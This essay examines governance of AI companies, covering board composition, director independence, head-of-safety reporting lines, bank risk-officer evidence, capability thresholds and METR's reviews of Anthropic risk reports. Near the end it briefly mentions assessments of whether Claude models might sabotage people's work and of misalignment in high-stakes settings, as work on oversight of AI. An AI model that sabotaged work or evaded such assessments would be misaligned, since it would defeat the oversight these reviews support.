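*Advising and Monitoring CEOs* (Baldenius, Melumad and Meng, 2010) shows that some chief executives would want more monitoring than shareholders do, although one might expect a powerful chief executive to pick directors who won't look too closely.

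In their model, a board of fixed size decides how much to invest. Some directors are monitors, who try to discover what the chief executive already knows. The others are advisers, who look for relevant facts that the chief executive does not know. The chief executive wants to invest b more than is best for shareholders. The board can make the decision itself or delegate it and still veto an investment that contradicts what its monitors have found.

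When a board makes a decision itself and its monitors fail, it has to rely on a vague report from the chief executive. If it delegates the decision instead, it accepts the chief executive's bias and loses some of what its advisers learned when they pass it on. A board made up mostly of monitors has little knowledge of its own to lose, so it is more willing to delegate.

With the values that Baldenius and colleagues use for their charts and a bias of 0.2, their equations imply that shareholders would want about 12% of directors to be monitors and the board to make the decision. But if more than about 29% are monitors, the board does better to delegate the decision to the chief executive. A chief executive who controls nominations would therefore choose slightly more than 29%, accepting closer scrutiny in order to make the decision. With a bias below about 0.17, the chief executive would choose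 fewer monitors than shareholders want, as one would expect. With a very large bias, the board would make the decision itself, whoever its members were.

A chief executive can also keep control by choosing projects that outsiders find hard to understand. In the same example, making a project complex enough lets a chief executive keep the decision even with a bias as high as 0.97. Shareholders may be able to prevent this by appointing mostly advisers in advance, because such a board is more likely to decide for itself. The published version, *Board composition and CEO power* (2014), also concludes that rules meant to strengthen monitoring can do harm.

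At an AI company, monitors might be lawyers and auditors who check whether staff followed the safety framework, while advisers might be scientists who know of dangers that management has missed. A board with many lawyers and few scientists could scrutinize procedure closely and still leave every release decision to the chief executive. In the model, each director does only one kind of work, but a specialist in AI evaluations could do both. Baldenius and colleagues warn against equating either role with insiders or outsiders. Among outside directors, former entrepreneurs are more likely to be advisers and former regulators are more likely to be monitors.

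### The chief executive as the only insider

Many American companies have gone further than the exchanges require and removed every executive except the chief executive from their boards. According to Chief Executive's *Some Boards can be too Independent, Research Says*, the share of S&P 1500 companies with such boards rose from 41% in 2000 to 73%.

*Home Alone* (Zorn, Shropshire and colleagues, 2017) compared companies whose chief executive was the only inside director with companies that had more insiders. The sample covered 1,638 companies from 2003 to 2014, according to Wright State University's *Wright State business researchers contribute to study featured in Forbes* (2017). Chief executives who were the only insider received about 82% more pay than their company's size, performance and other characteristics would predict, or an extra $4.7 million a year. They earned $7.39 million more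 than the average of the next four executives, while the gap at the other companies was $4.4 million.

Companies with a lone insider were also 27% more likely to commit financial misconduct, which *Board Composition* (2017) defines as restatements that went beyond clerical errors and minor accounting issues. If three in a hundred companies with several insiders made such restatements, just under four in a hundred companies with a lone insider would. Companies with a lone insider also had a return on assets about 10% lower, which would mean, for example, 9% instead of 10%.

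Zorn and colleagues think outside directors lose a source who can contradict the chief executive when no other executive sits on the board. Other executives often present to the board without being members, but as Posner notes, they are unlikely to challenge someone who can easily fire them. Scrutiny by stock analysts and large investors reduced the problems with excess pay and performance but did not reduce misconduct. Misconduct is the outcome closest to a false safety claim, so an AI company should not count on investors to make up for information its board doesn't get.

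These results may exaggerate the value of an extra insider. A domineering chief executive might keep other executives off the board, demand high pay and tolerate bad accounting. If so, adding one executive to the board would change little. Zorn and colleagues tried to correct for this by using other factors to predict which companies had a lone insider, but that works only if those factors had no separate effect on the outcomes. An 82% difference in pay is also a lot to attribute to one or two board seats.

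Other research suggests that some of the directors who left after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had been useful. Donald Bowen compared companies that had to replace or add directors with companies that could comply by relabeling existing ones. *Board Composition* reports that the companies that kept the same people did significantly better. But the directors who failed the independence test included outsiders with business ties as well as executives, so the result does not show the value of executives alone.

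A second executive helps most if he or she is willing to disagree with the chief executive. Palazzolo (2026) lists two executives on Anthropic's board, Dario and Daniela Amodei. They are siblings who co-founded the company, so their views are probably less independent of each other than those of two unrelated executives would be.

### Insiders with a reputation elsewhere

Masulis and Mobbs, in *Are All Inside Directors the Same*, tested whether executives make better directors when they depend less on the chief executive. They looked for inside directors who also sat on the board of an unrelated company. These directors have a reputation to protect and may find another job more easily, so they should be more willing to share unwelcome information. The sample covered 2,137 American companies from 1997 to 2006 and left out banks, utilities and companies whose chief executive was 64 or older.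 About a tenth of the inside directors held an outside seat.

Companies with one of these directors had an operating return on assets 1.32 percentage points higher than companies with only other inside directors. At a company of average size, this was worth about $72 million a year. Companies with one of these directors also had an 8.8% higher ratio of market value to book value of assets, and were less likely to overstate their earnings. The advantages in performance and value were larger at research-intensive companies, where outside directors presumably find it harder to get information on their own.

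Successful companies might have executives whom other boards want. To test for this, Masulis and Mobbs matched companies whose executives had just gained a first outside board seat with similar companies whose inside directors had none. The two groups had performed about equally well beforehand. Afterward, the ratio of market to book value rose by 7.1% at the companies whose executives had gained seats and fell by 8.4% at the others. There were only 91 matched observations, though, and other boards may be good at spotting executives whose own companies are about to do well.

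Share prices support the idea that the outside seat matters. When inside directors joined an unrelated board, their own company's shares rose an average of 0.84 percentage points more than expected over three days. The shares had not risen significantly when many of the same executives joined their own company's board. Investors may have thought the outside seat made an executive more independent, or may just have learned that someone else thought highly of that person. A third outside seat had a negative effect, perhaps because the executive would be too busy.

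Masulis and Mobbs partly disagree with Zorn and colleagues. They found little evidence that ordinary inside directors help, except at research-intensive companies, where these directors were associated with higher valuations. Ordinary insiders were also more common where the chief executive had served longer and owned more stock, which suggests that some were there as allies. An AI company that wants a second executive on its board should therefore consider who that person is, and particularly how much they depend on keeping the job.

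Few heads of AI safety sit on other companies' boards, but a strong reputation among researchers or a university post to return to could give them similar independence. Stock that they would forfeit on leaving would make them less independent. So would a plan to join a rival, which might make them independent of the chief executive but not of the industry.

### A board seat for the head of safety

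An AI company could give its head of safety a board seat, a standing right to report to the directors without the chief executive present, or neither. It has the same options for its chief scientist, whose job is usually to make models more capable. The chief scientist may understand the models better than anyone else in the company but has more to gain from a release than the head of safety does.

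A head of safety with a board seat would hear the commercial arguments for a launch and could answer them before the vote. Outside directors could ask the head of safety for a second opinion as soon as the chief executive made a doubtful claim. An inside director can also vote against the chief executive, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, did in 2023.

A head of safety who sat on the board would be judging his or her own work. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy, approves each Risk Report together with the chief executive. If that officer were also a director, he or she would vote on the same report whenever it needed the board's approval. Other directors might defer to the officer as the expert, and the board's review would then add little to management's.

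A private reporting right gives directors the information without this conflict. It can avoid the problem that Adams and Ferreira describe, because the chief executive no longer decides alone what the board learns. The private meetings should follow a regular schedule, since a special request for one would alert the chief executive that something was wrong.

The right is worth little if using it can cost the head of safety the job. Suppose that person has $5 million in stock that has not yet vested and sees a 40% chance of dismissal for contradicting the chief executive. Speaking up then has an expected cost of $2 million. If dismissal requires the board's consent and the chance falls to 5%, the expected cost is $250,000. A board seat alone does not solve this problem, because a chief executive can usually fire an executive who is also a director:

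| Arrangement | Who can end the person's job | Who can end the person's access to the board |
|---|---|---|
| Board seat | Chief executive | Shareholders, or whoever else can remove directors |
| Board seat that the person must give up on leaving the company | Chief executive | Chief executive, by ending the job |
| Right to report | Chief executive | Chief executive, by ending the job |
| Right to report, with dismissal only by the board | Board | Board |
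| Neither | Chief executive | Chief executive, who decides whether to allow any |

The board would also need a say in the head of safety's appointment, pay and budget. Otherwise the chief executive could choose someone unlikely to object, or give someone who does object too few staff to test anything properly.

Anthropic has some of these protections. Under its policy, as published in February 2026, the board sees the internal reviewers' comments on each Risk Report and gets quarterly updates on reports that staff may have broken the policy. Employees can also take a complaint about the officer to a director. But the policy's governance section does not give the officer private sessions with the board or specify who can dismiss the officer.

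A company could also reasonably give its head of safety neither a board seat nor a right to report to the board. Researchers and managers may stop confiding in a head of safety who reports to the board without the chief executive's knowledge, just as a chief executive may stop confiding in a tough board. The head of safety would then have less to report. A single line of command also makes it harder for the chief executive to blame someone else when a release goes wrong.

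A board could get its second opinion from outside the company instead. Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers of a Risk Report may not have a financial interest in the company, and since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request such a review and approve the reviewers (Anthropic). But outside reviewers mostly learn what the company shows them, while the head of safety may know which tests staff wanted to run and didn't.

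The best of these options for a head of safety seems to be the right to report to the board, with only the board able to dismiss them. This gets information to the directors without asking them to treat the head of safety as an impartial judge. A board seat makes more sense for an executive who does not prepare the safety claim and has a strong reputation outside the company. These conclusions rely on theory and on studies of profit, pay and accounting, because nobody has compared these arrangements at AI companies.

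## Ties that compromise independent directors

Outside directors do not depend on the chief executive for a salary, but they can depend on him or her in other ways. Stock exchanges' independence tests exclude recent employees, close relatives and people who receive large payments from the company. A director can pass these tests and still be an old friend of the chief executive, owe him or her the board seat, or hope for a job at the company.

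### Directors who joined under the chief executive

A co-opted director is one who joined the board after the current chief executive took office. The chief executive usually had some say in the appointment, so the director may feel loyal in return. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, calculated this share for companies in the S&P 1500 index from 1996 to 2010:

co-option = directors who joined under the current chief executive ÷ all directors

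The average was 0.47. The average board had nearly ten members, almost seven of them independent, but only about half of the independent directors had been there before the chief executive.

Coles and colleagues then examined how readily boards dismissed chief executives after poor share returns. When co-option rose by 0.32 from its average, or about three seats on a board of ten, the link between poor returns and dismissal weakened by almost two-thirds. The same increase was associated with 7% higher pay for the chief executive, about $345,000 a year. The overall share of independent directors explained little of this. Boards monitored more closely when a larger share of their independent directors had joined before the chief executive took office.

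The measure of dismissal is crude. Companies rarely admit to firing a chief executive, so the researchers counted anyone who left before the age of 60, which would include people who left for a better job. Co-option also rises with a chief executive's time in office, so it might just reflect the power of a long-serving chief executive. Coles and colleagues removed the part of co-option explained by time in office and got mostly similar results.

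They also used the exchange rules that followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as a natural experiment. Companies without an independent majority had to recruit new independent directors, all of whom joined under the current chief executive, so the rules increased co-option at the companies that regulators most wanted to reform. The results were broadly consistent with those of the other tests. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (2025) reports that the number of co-opted directors has been rising since the Act.

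Co-opted boards also seem reluctant to adopt rules that could hurt the chief executive later. *Not clawing the hand that feeds you* found that they were less likely to adopt clawbacks, which let a company take back pay it has already awarded. The difference was larger at companies that were more likely to have to use them. An AI company with a co-opted board might similarly avoid tying executives' pay to safety when a safety failure is most likely.

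*The bright side of co‐opted boards* found that co-opted boards promote innovation, because managers worry less about losing their jobs if a risky project fails. That security could help or harm AI safety, since it makes it easier for a chief executive to delay a launch, but also to push one through against the board's wishes.

The measure is less useful at a company whose founder is still in charge. Every outside director at Anthropic joined under its founding chief executive and so counts as co-opted, even those the Long-Term Benefit Trust elected. Asking who chose each director is more informative at such a company.

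### Friends and relabeled directors

Wintoki and Xi (2019), in *Friendly directors and the cost of regulatory compliance*, found that some companies complied with the new rules by replacing insiders with people the chief executive probably knew. They called an independent director friendly if he or she had overlapped with the chief executive at an employer, a university, a club or a charity, or in a branch of the armed forces. This definition includes people who attended the same large university and never met, and misses friends who met in other ways.

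The data cover 13,547 company-years from 2000 to 2010. At companies that already had an independent majority in 2003, about 9% of independent directors were friendly throughout the period. At the other companies, the share rose from about 6% to just over 12%, and almost all of the increase came after 2002. Even then, that was less than one director on a typical board.

Wintoki and Xi think adding friendly directors was a sensible response to the rules. The increase was largest at small, young companies that few analysts followed, where outsiders have the most trouble getting information and a chief executive may confide only in someone familiar. Profits did not fall at companies that added friendly directors. But where outsiders found monitoring difficult, chief executives with more friends on the board received more cash pay and were less likely to lose their jobs after poor results. An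 earlier study by Fracassi and Tate found that friendly directors made company performance worse on average. At an AI company, a friendly board might hear more about a model's problems but be less willing to act on them.

Who nominates a director also matters. Between 2004 and 2008, chief executives were more likely than search firms and others, such as major shareholders, to nominate friendly directors.

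Some companies complied by relabeling existing directors as independent rather than recruiting new ones. Donald Bowen explains on CLS Blue Sky Blog that those directors' ties to the chief executive had hardly changed. These companies performed better than the companies that had to change their boards, and they put a 28.3% larger share of their investment into research and acquisitions.

Bowen argues that it was effectively random which companies could relabel directors, so the difference probably reflects the knowledge that the other companies lost. But a board that oversees AI safety may need to discourage some profitable research. Bowen's result is also a reason not to trust a rise in the number of independent directors, and it does not show that relabeled directors would refuse a chief executive.

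### Payments, shares and future jobs

A payment can give a director a stake in a particular decision. *Dodiya v. Franklin* (Will, 2026), a ruling by Delaware's Court of Chancery, describes the sale of Whole Earth Brands, a sweetener maker, to a company controlled by the investor Martin Franklin. Irwin Simon, the executive chairman, sat on the three-person committee that recommended the sale. On the day the board approved it, Simon signed a six-month consulting agreement that would pay him $1.4 million when the sale closed. These are a shareholder's allegations, which the judge had to accept as true at that stage, and she allowed the claim against Simon to proceed.

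Shares give a director a financial stake in every major decision, but the stock exchanges' independence tests largely ignore them. At a fast-growing AI company, they can be worth more than a director's fees. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 and that it could be valued at more than $2 trillion when it lists on the stock market. At $2 trillion, shares worth $5 million in May would be worth about $10 million, ignoring any dilution. If refusing a release then cut the share price by 5%, a director who owned those shares would lose about $500,000. By comparison, one Whole Earth director earned about $169,000 a year for sitting on another company's board.

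A director's hope of future work is harder to detect because no money has changed hands. Will cites an earlier Delaware case about directors whom one financier had appointed to at least five boards. The court found it plausible that they would "expect to be considered" for more appointments.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, served on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust from January to August 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026), and left to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. Trustees who are considering a job at the company they oversee have a reason not to antagonize its managers, and outsiders cannot tell when they began considering it. Cuéllar's move is not, however, evidence that he had gone easy on Anthropic.

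### Delaware's presumption of independence

Delaware made it harder to challenge a director's independence in court when it amended its corporate law in March 2025. If the board of a company listed on a national stock exchange has determined that a director meets the exchange's independence test, courts must now presume that the director is disinterested in any transaction to which he or she is not a party.

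Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, this presumption can be overcome only by "substantial and particularized facts" showing that the director has a material interest in the transaction, or a material relationship with someone who does. A relationship is material if it would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity. Nomination by an interested person is not enough on its own, so co-option alone cannot rebut the presumption, however strongly it predicts weak monitoring.

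The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the law's main provisions in *Rutledge v. Clearway* in February 2026. In *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026), Debevoise welcomed the decision for making transactions easier to plan after several years of upheaval over how courts review conflicts of interest.

That June, a lower court first interpreted the presumption in *Ayers v. Foley*, a case about a $50 million stock award to William Foley, founder and chairman of the insurance company Fidelity National Financial. Sidley's *Heightened Means Heightened* explains that the shareholder pointed to directors who had served on other boards with Foley, collected fees for a decade and invested alongside him in professional sports teams. The court found these ties insufficient, but it let a challenge to the directors' own pay continue because the presumption does not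 protect directors who approve their own awards.

In the Whole Earth ruling, which followed in August, Will found that two directors' past ties did not overcome the presumption. Ira Lamel had worked for Simon's previous company until 2014 and earned at least $12 million there. Michael Goss had received more than $2 million for serving on a board to which Franklin had appointed him. Will noted that courts had long treated a past business relationship as insufficient to compromise a director's independence, so Lamel would probably have counted as independent before 2025 as well.

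The presumption would apply to Anthropic's directors once its shares are listed. It would rarely matter to a release decision, which is not usually a deal between the company and an insider, but it could matter afterward. Shareholders who want to sue on a company's behalf, as Boeing's did, generally have to show that the board cannot fairly decide whether to sue. In *Ayers*, the court applied the presumption to that step. Shareholders can still argue that the directors themselves would probably be liable, but they will now find it harder to argue that the directors are too close to the chief executive.

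### Few AI experts without ties

Few people can judge a safety claim about a frontier model, and many of them learned how by working for, advising, or selling to the companies that build these models.

Paul Christiano is one of the most qualified overseers any AI company has appointed, but he is also a former OpenAI employee. In 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join its board and its Safety and Security Committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then founded a nonprofit research group and evaluated frontier models for the US government. He left OpenAI five years before the appointment, longer than the three years the New York Stock Exchange requires before a former employee can count as independent. The foundation did not mention in its announcement whether he kept any financial stake in OpenAI.

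Christiano also has an intellectual tie. He did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of the models' answers, and he may have to assess safeguards derived from it. An inventor can be too attached to a method but may also know its weaknesses better than anyone else.

Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, had a different kind of tie when he joined OpenAI's board in 2024. He was a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, a start-up that works on AI safety and security. AI developers are likely customers for such a firm. A director with a stake in a testing company could gain or lose from an AI developer's choice of testers, even without owning shares in the developer.

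Experts recruited from universities may also have ties to AI companies. The Harvard Crimson reports that the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak also holds a technical post at OpenAI and the physicist Michael Brenner does AI research for Google. Christopher Stubbs, the Harvard astrophysicist who joined Anthropic's trust in October 2026, had helped Harvard's faculty get access to Anthropic's models. His successor as Harvard's adviser on AI had just spent a year working with Anthropic. Stubbs's link is weak, since he was acting for a customer, but it shows how hard it is to find a technical expert with no connection to AI companies.

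Directors can also acquire a conflict of interest after they join. Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to board of directors* identifies Kreps as the chief executive of Confluent, a data infrastructure company. IBM later bought Confluent, completing the purchase in March 2026, according to the Japanese trade site Cloud Watch (2026). Kreps left Anthropic's board in May. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) guesses that he left because of a conflict of interest. The trust had not filled his seat by early October, which left six directors. loops notes that Anthropic's chief executive can break a tied vote.

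### Remedies and their costs

A strict ban on ties would exclude many of the people who understand safety claims best. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the ties weaken a director's willingness to refuse. The figures below are invented, and treat the whole board as if it were one director who had already received the evidence:

| Director | Understands the danger | Votes to stop if so | Both |
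|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist without ties | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Expert with strong ties | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Expert with weak ties | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Expert without ties | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

An expert does better than the generalist here as long as the expert's chance of voting to stop is above 0.3. A former employee who left years ago and owns no shares is probably above that threshold, while one with a fortune in company stock may not be. The comparison is too favorable to experts, because a biased expert can also mislead colleagues who would otherwise be cautious.

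Banning independent directors from holding shares in the company seems a good place to start. Anthropic already applies this principle to its trust, whose special class of stock has no economic value. A company with such a ban would have to pay directors in cash. Former employees would have to sell any shares before joining the board, which could mean giving up a large future gain. Some good candidates would refuse to join on these terms. The ban should also cover shares in rival developers, since a director who owns them could profit from an unnecessary delay at the company.

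Cooling-off periods before board service deprive a board of more expertise than those after it. If a company barred former employees from its board for five years instead of three, it would exclude people who know how its tests work in practice, and those who did qualify might be out of date. A two-year ban on working for the company after leaving the board wouldn't have this effect. It would have prevented Cuéllar's move and would mainly deter candidates who wanted the option of joining the company later.

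Directors on fixed terms don't need to please whoever decides on reappointment, provided that they cannot serve again. But fixed terms can also increase co-option. Chief executives in Coles and colleagues' sample had been in office for about eight years on average. If every director served a single five-year term, a chief executive who stayed eight years would outlast everyone who was on the board at the start. Fixed terms are therefore safer when someone other than the chief executive chooses the replacements. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to loops. That keeps the choice away from management but gives a new trustee little time to learn.

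Disclosure takes little effort and excludes nobody, but it relies on people to report their ties fully. In the Whole Earth case, the bank advising the committee gave the board a memorandum on its past work for Franklin's companies. According to the complaint, the memorandum omitted a $1.85 billion acquisition on which the bank was advising one of those companies. An AI company could publish each director's shareholdings, consulting clients, research funding and job discussions with AI developers, and update the list before every major release decision.

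Recusal, in which a director stays out of a decision, works best when the conflict concerns a single deal. Even then, the company has to enforce it. Whole Earth's chief executive, who was Franklin's son, recused himself from the sale, but the board later sent him confidential papers and let him attend a meeting where it discussed his father's offer. A safety expert's ties to an AI company may affect every release, so recusal could leave the board without its expert whenever it needs one. In his government post, Christiano has agreed to recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. This protects the government from a conflict, but it also keeps one of its most experienced evaluators from evaluating models.

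Experts from nearby fields have fewer ties. Stubbs helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, a result few physicists had expected, and he sits on JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. He knows how to question a surprising measurement but would need help judging whether testers had found everything a model could do. A board could pair someone like him with a specialist who has disclosed ties, and let him ask the specialist to explain the evidence before the vote. It could also pay an evaluator with no stake in the company to check that explanation.

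## How safety information reaches the board

Even a capable director can judge only the evidence that reaches the board. At an AI company, a safety finding starts with an engineer and usually passes through several managers before a director sees it. Each manager can shorten it, delay it or decide that it doesn't matter.

### From the engineer to the vote

A safety finding can be weakened or delayed on its way to the board without anyone lying. Suppose an engineer sees a new model break into a practice computer network in 6 of 200 attempts, when the company had expected it to fail every time. The engineer has to decide whether this is a real ability or a fault in the test and, with a launch two weeks away, may never write it up. If the engineer does, a team leader combines the result with dozens of others and summarizes it as "rarely succeeded". The internal safety panel asks for a repeat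 of the test, which takes ten days. Management then tells the board that the safeguards are sufficient, and the finding appears as one line in an appendix, perhaps after the launch.

If each of five people passes on the finding intact nine times in ten, it reaches the board only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. A second route improves the odds. Let p be the chance that the finding survives each of n handovers, and q the chance that a separate channel delivers it:

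P(reaches) = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)(1 − q)

With q = 0.5, the chance rises from 59% to about 80%. These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that the two routes fail independently. They would not be independent if the head of safety briefed the board in private but relied on the team leader's summary, because a finding left out of that summary would be lost to both routes.

Some problems go unreported because the company has not noticed them. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. It had not noticed the gap earlier, according to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Better reporting to the board would not have helped during those months, because the company had no finding to report.

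### Chief risk officers at banks

Banks have spent decades trying to get bad news past the people who profit from ignoring it. Many rely on a chief risk officer, the executive who measures and reports risk across the whole firm. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied how much authority these officers had at 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the country's banking assets in 2007. They searched company filings from 1994 to 2009 for six measures:

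| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| The bank has a chief risk officer | 81% of cases |
| The officer ranks as an executive | 40% of cases |
| The officer is among the five best-paid executives | 21% of cases |
| The officer's pay, without shares, relative to the chief executive's total pay | 31% |
| The board's risk committee includes an independent director with financial experience | 31% of cases |
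| The risk committee met more often than the average bank's | 44% of cases |

They combined the six into a Risk Management Index, where each x is one of the measures and each w is its weight:

RMI = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

Ellul and Yerramilli weighted the six measures using principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique that chooses the weights so that the index captures as much of the measures' shared variation as possible. They therefore did not have to decide whether rank matters more than pay.

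Their main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year (about thirteen days). The mean was 4.7%. Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, higher profits and better stock returns during the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. In other years, banks with a higher index did not have better stock returns, so shareholders had little reason to demand a strong risk officer before the crisis.

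A cautious bank might both give its risk officer more power and avoid dangerous loans, in which case the officer would not be the reason for its safety. Ellul and Yerramilli found that the banks with the highest tail risk in 1998, the year of the Russian financial crisis, had weaker risk management over the next decade and did not strengthen it more than other banks did. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change, which could explain both the weak controls and the losses. But the link between weak risk management and tail risk also held when they compared each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of anything permanent about a bank. They think that risk officers do restrain risk, and that changes in banks' appetite for risk also explain part of the link.

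The index doesn't record whom the officer reports to. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) includes this information for about 85 mostly large American banks. From July 2007 to December 2008, banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had higher stock returns and return on equity than the others, while banks whose officer reported to the chief executive did worse. Most of the other risk management features examined, in this group or in a wider sample of 372 banks, made no significant difference.

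Aebi and colleagues argue that a bank chief executive who wants growth has a conflict of interest with an officer whose job is to limit risk. They add that hiring a strong risk officer can look like a mistake in good years, when the bank earns less than rivals that take more risk. A head of safety at an AI company has the same problem, because everyone can see the revenue that a delay costs, while the harm it prevents may never be visible.

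The result comes from a small sample, and Aebi and colleagues could not reliably separate the effect of the reporting line from the effect of other traits of the banks that chose it. Still, it fits the theory that a chief executive who controls what the board is told will withhold some information.

### Silicon Valley Bank without a chief risk officer

Silicon Valley Bank's chief risk officer gave up the role in April 2022, just as interest rates began to rise steeply. The bank took about eight months to appoint a successor. It had invested much of its depositors' money in long-term bonds, which lose value when rates rise, and more than 90% of its deposits exceeded the government insurance limit. Regulators closed the bank on March 10, 2023, after customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day.

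The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, reviewed the failure that April. It concluded that the directors had not received adequate information from management about the bank's risks and had not held management accountable for them. Updates to the board did not highlight the bank's growing difficulty in raising cash until November 2022.

Managers had also made the risks look smaller. One measure of the damage that rising interest rates could do had exceeded the bank's limits on and off since 2017. In April 2022, managers changed an assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits in the bank. They had little evidence for the change, but it lowered the measured risk while the bank still held the same bonds. When the bank later failed its internal tests of whether it could survive a run, managers switched to less conservative assumptions.

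A chief risk officer with direct access to the board could have told directors that only the model had improved. But the vacancy only partly explains the problem, because the bank had been breaking its limits for years even when the post was filled. The board's risk committee met 18 times in 2022, according to the bank's proxy statement, so it had many chances to ask why a risky position suddenly looked safe.

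### Thresholds that managers cannot move

A board can decide how much risk it will accept before it knows how much the company is taking. Banks call this a risk appetite and usually express it as written limits. Gontarek and Belghitar, in *Risk governance*, studied American bank holding companies after regulators pressed them to adopt such practices at board level. The companies that adopted them performed better and had lower tail risk. Regulators were also demanding other reforms, which may explain part of the difference.

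The capability thresholds in an AI company's safety framework serve a similar purpose. If a board agrees in January that a model needs stronger safeguards once it succeeds in more than 2% of attempts to break into practice networks, there is little room to dispute that a 3% result in June requires them. Without that agreement, managers with a product ready to launch can argue that 3% is close to zero, and they may sincerely believe it.

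Silicon Valley Bank's managers kept their limit and changed the measurement. An AI company can do the same by using an easier test, or it can rewrite the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic replaced its simpler threshold definitions with more detailed ones in August 2026. More detail can make a threshold clearer, and early definitions in a young science will often need correcting. But when a definition changes, directors need to know whether the models would have crossed the old threshold as well as the new one.

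Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated by August, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. A board can learn almost nothing about the next model from a threshold tied to a saturated test. The board could require its own approval for any change to a threshold or to the test behind it, and refuse changes once staff have begun testing a model. It would need an exception for broken tests, and at least one member would have to be able to judge whether a test was broken or just producing unwelcome results.

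### Internal auditors and whistleblowers

A head of safety whom only the board can dismiss gives directors one source of information that does not depend on the chief executive. Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, proposed another, an internal audit team, in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023). Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's risk management works. They are independent of senior managers and report to the board, usually through its audit committee.

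At an AI company, research and product teams would be responsible for the risks their models create, and safety staff would test the models and challenge those teams. Internal auditors would check that both groups were doing their jobs. Schuett argues that auditors could find practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and act as a contact for whistleblowers. He also warns that auditors slow a company down, that senior managers can gain undue influence over them, and that their usefulness depends on their ability to spot problems.

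An internal auditor with little knowledge of AI could compare the engineer's log with the board's paper and see that "6 of 200" had become "rarely succeeded", but could not judge whether 200 attempts were enough. The auditor's independence from the safety team matters because that team may have written the board's paper.

Whistleblowing is useful when every official channel has failed. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to let staff who work on catastrophic risks report dangers anonymously inside the company. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, though a report need not be shared with anyone accused in it. Boeing's board had no such arrangement before the 737 MAX crashes, and employees' complaints did not reach it.

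A launch can come less than a quarter after a finding, though, and anonymity offers little protection if only three people ran the test. The law also helps only if an employee realizes something is wrong, which in a large company may require combining results from several teams.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's own risk assessments several times, with very different levels of access. For its review of a pilot report on whether Claude models might sabotage people's work (METR, 2025), it read drafts and obtained further evidence from Anthropic. Both organizations revised their documents as a result.

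The next spring, METR (2026) examined what Anthropic's February report said about the danger of AI speeding up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, and METR criticized the survey's sample size, its wording and the coarseness of its questions. A director trained in statistics could have raised most of these objections without knowing much about AI.

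METR had less information in October 2026. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

METR had much better access for its November 2026 assessments. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen people. They saw internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI. METR took no payment but could use Anthropic's models for free.

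Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. A composite of many benchmarks gave an estimate of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

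Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less confident private version with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

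In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

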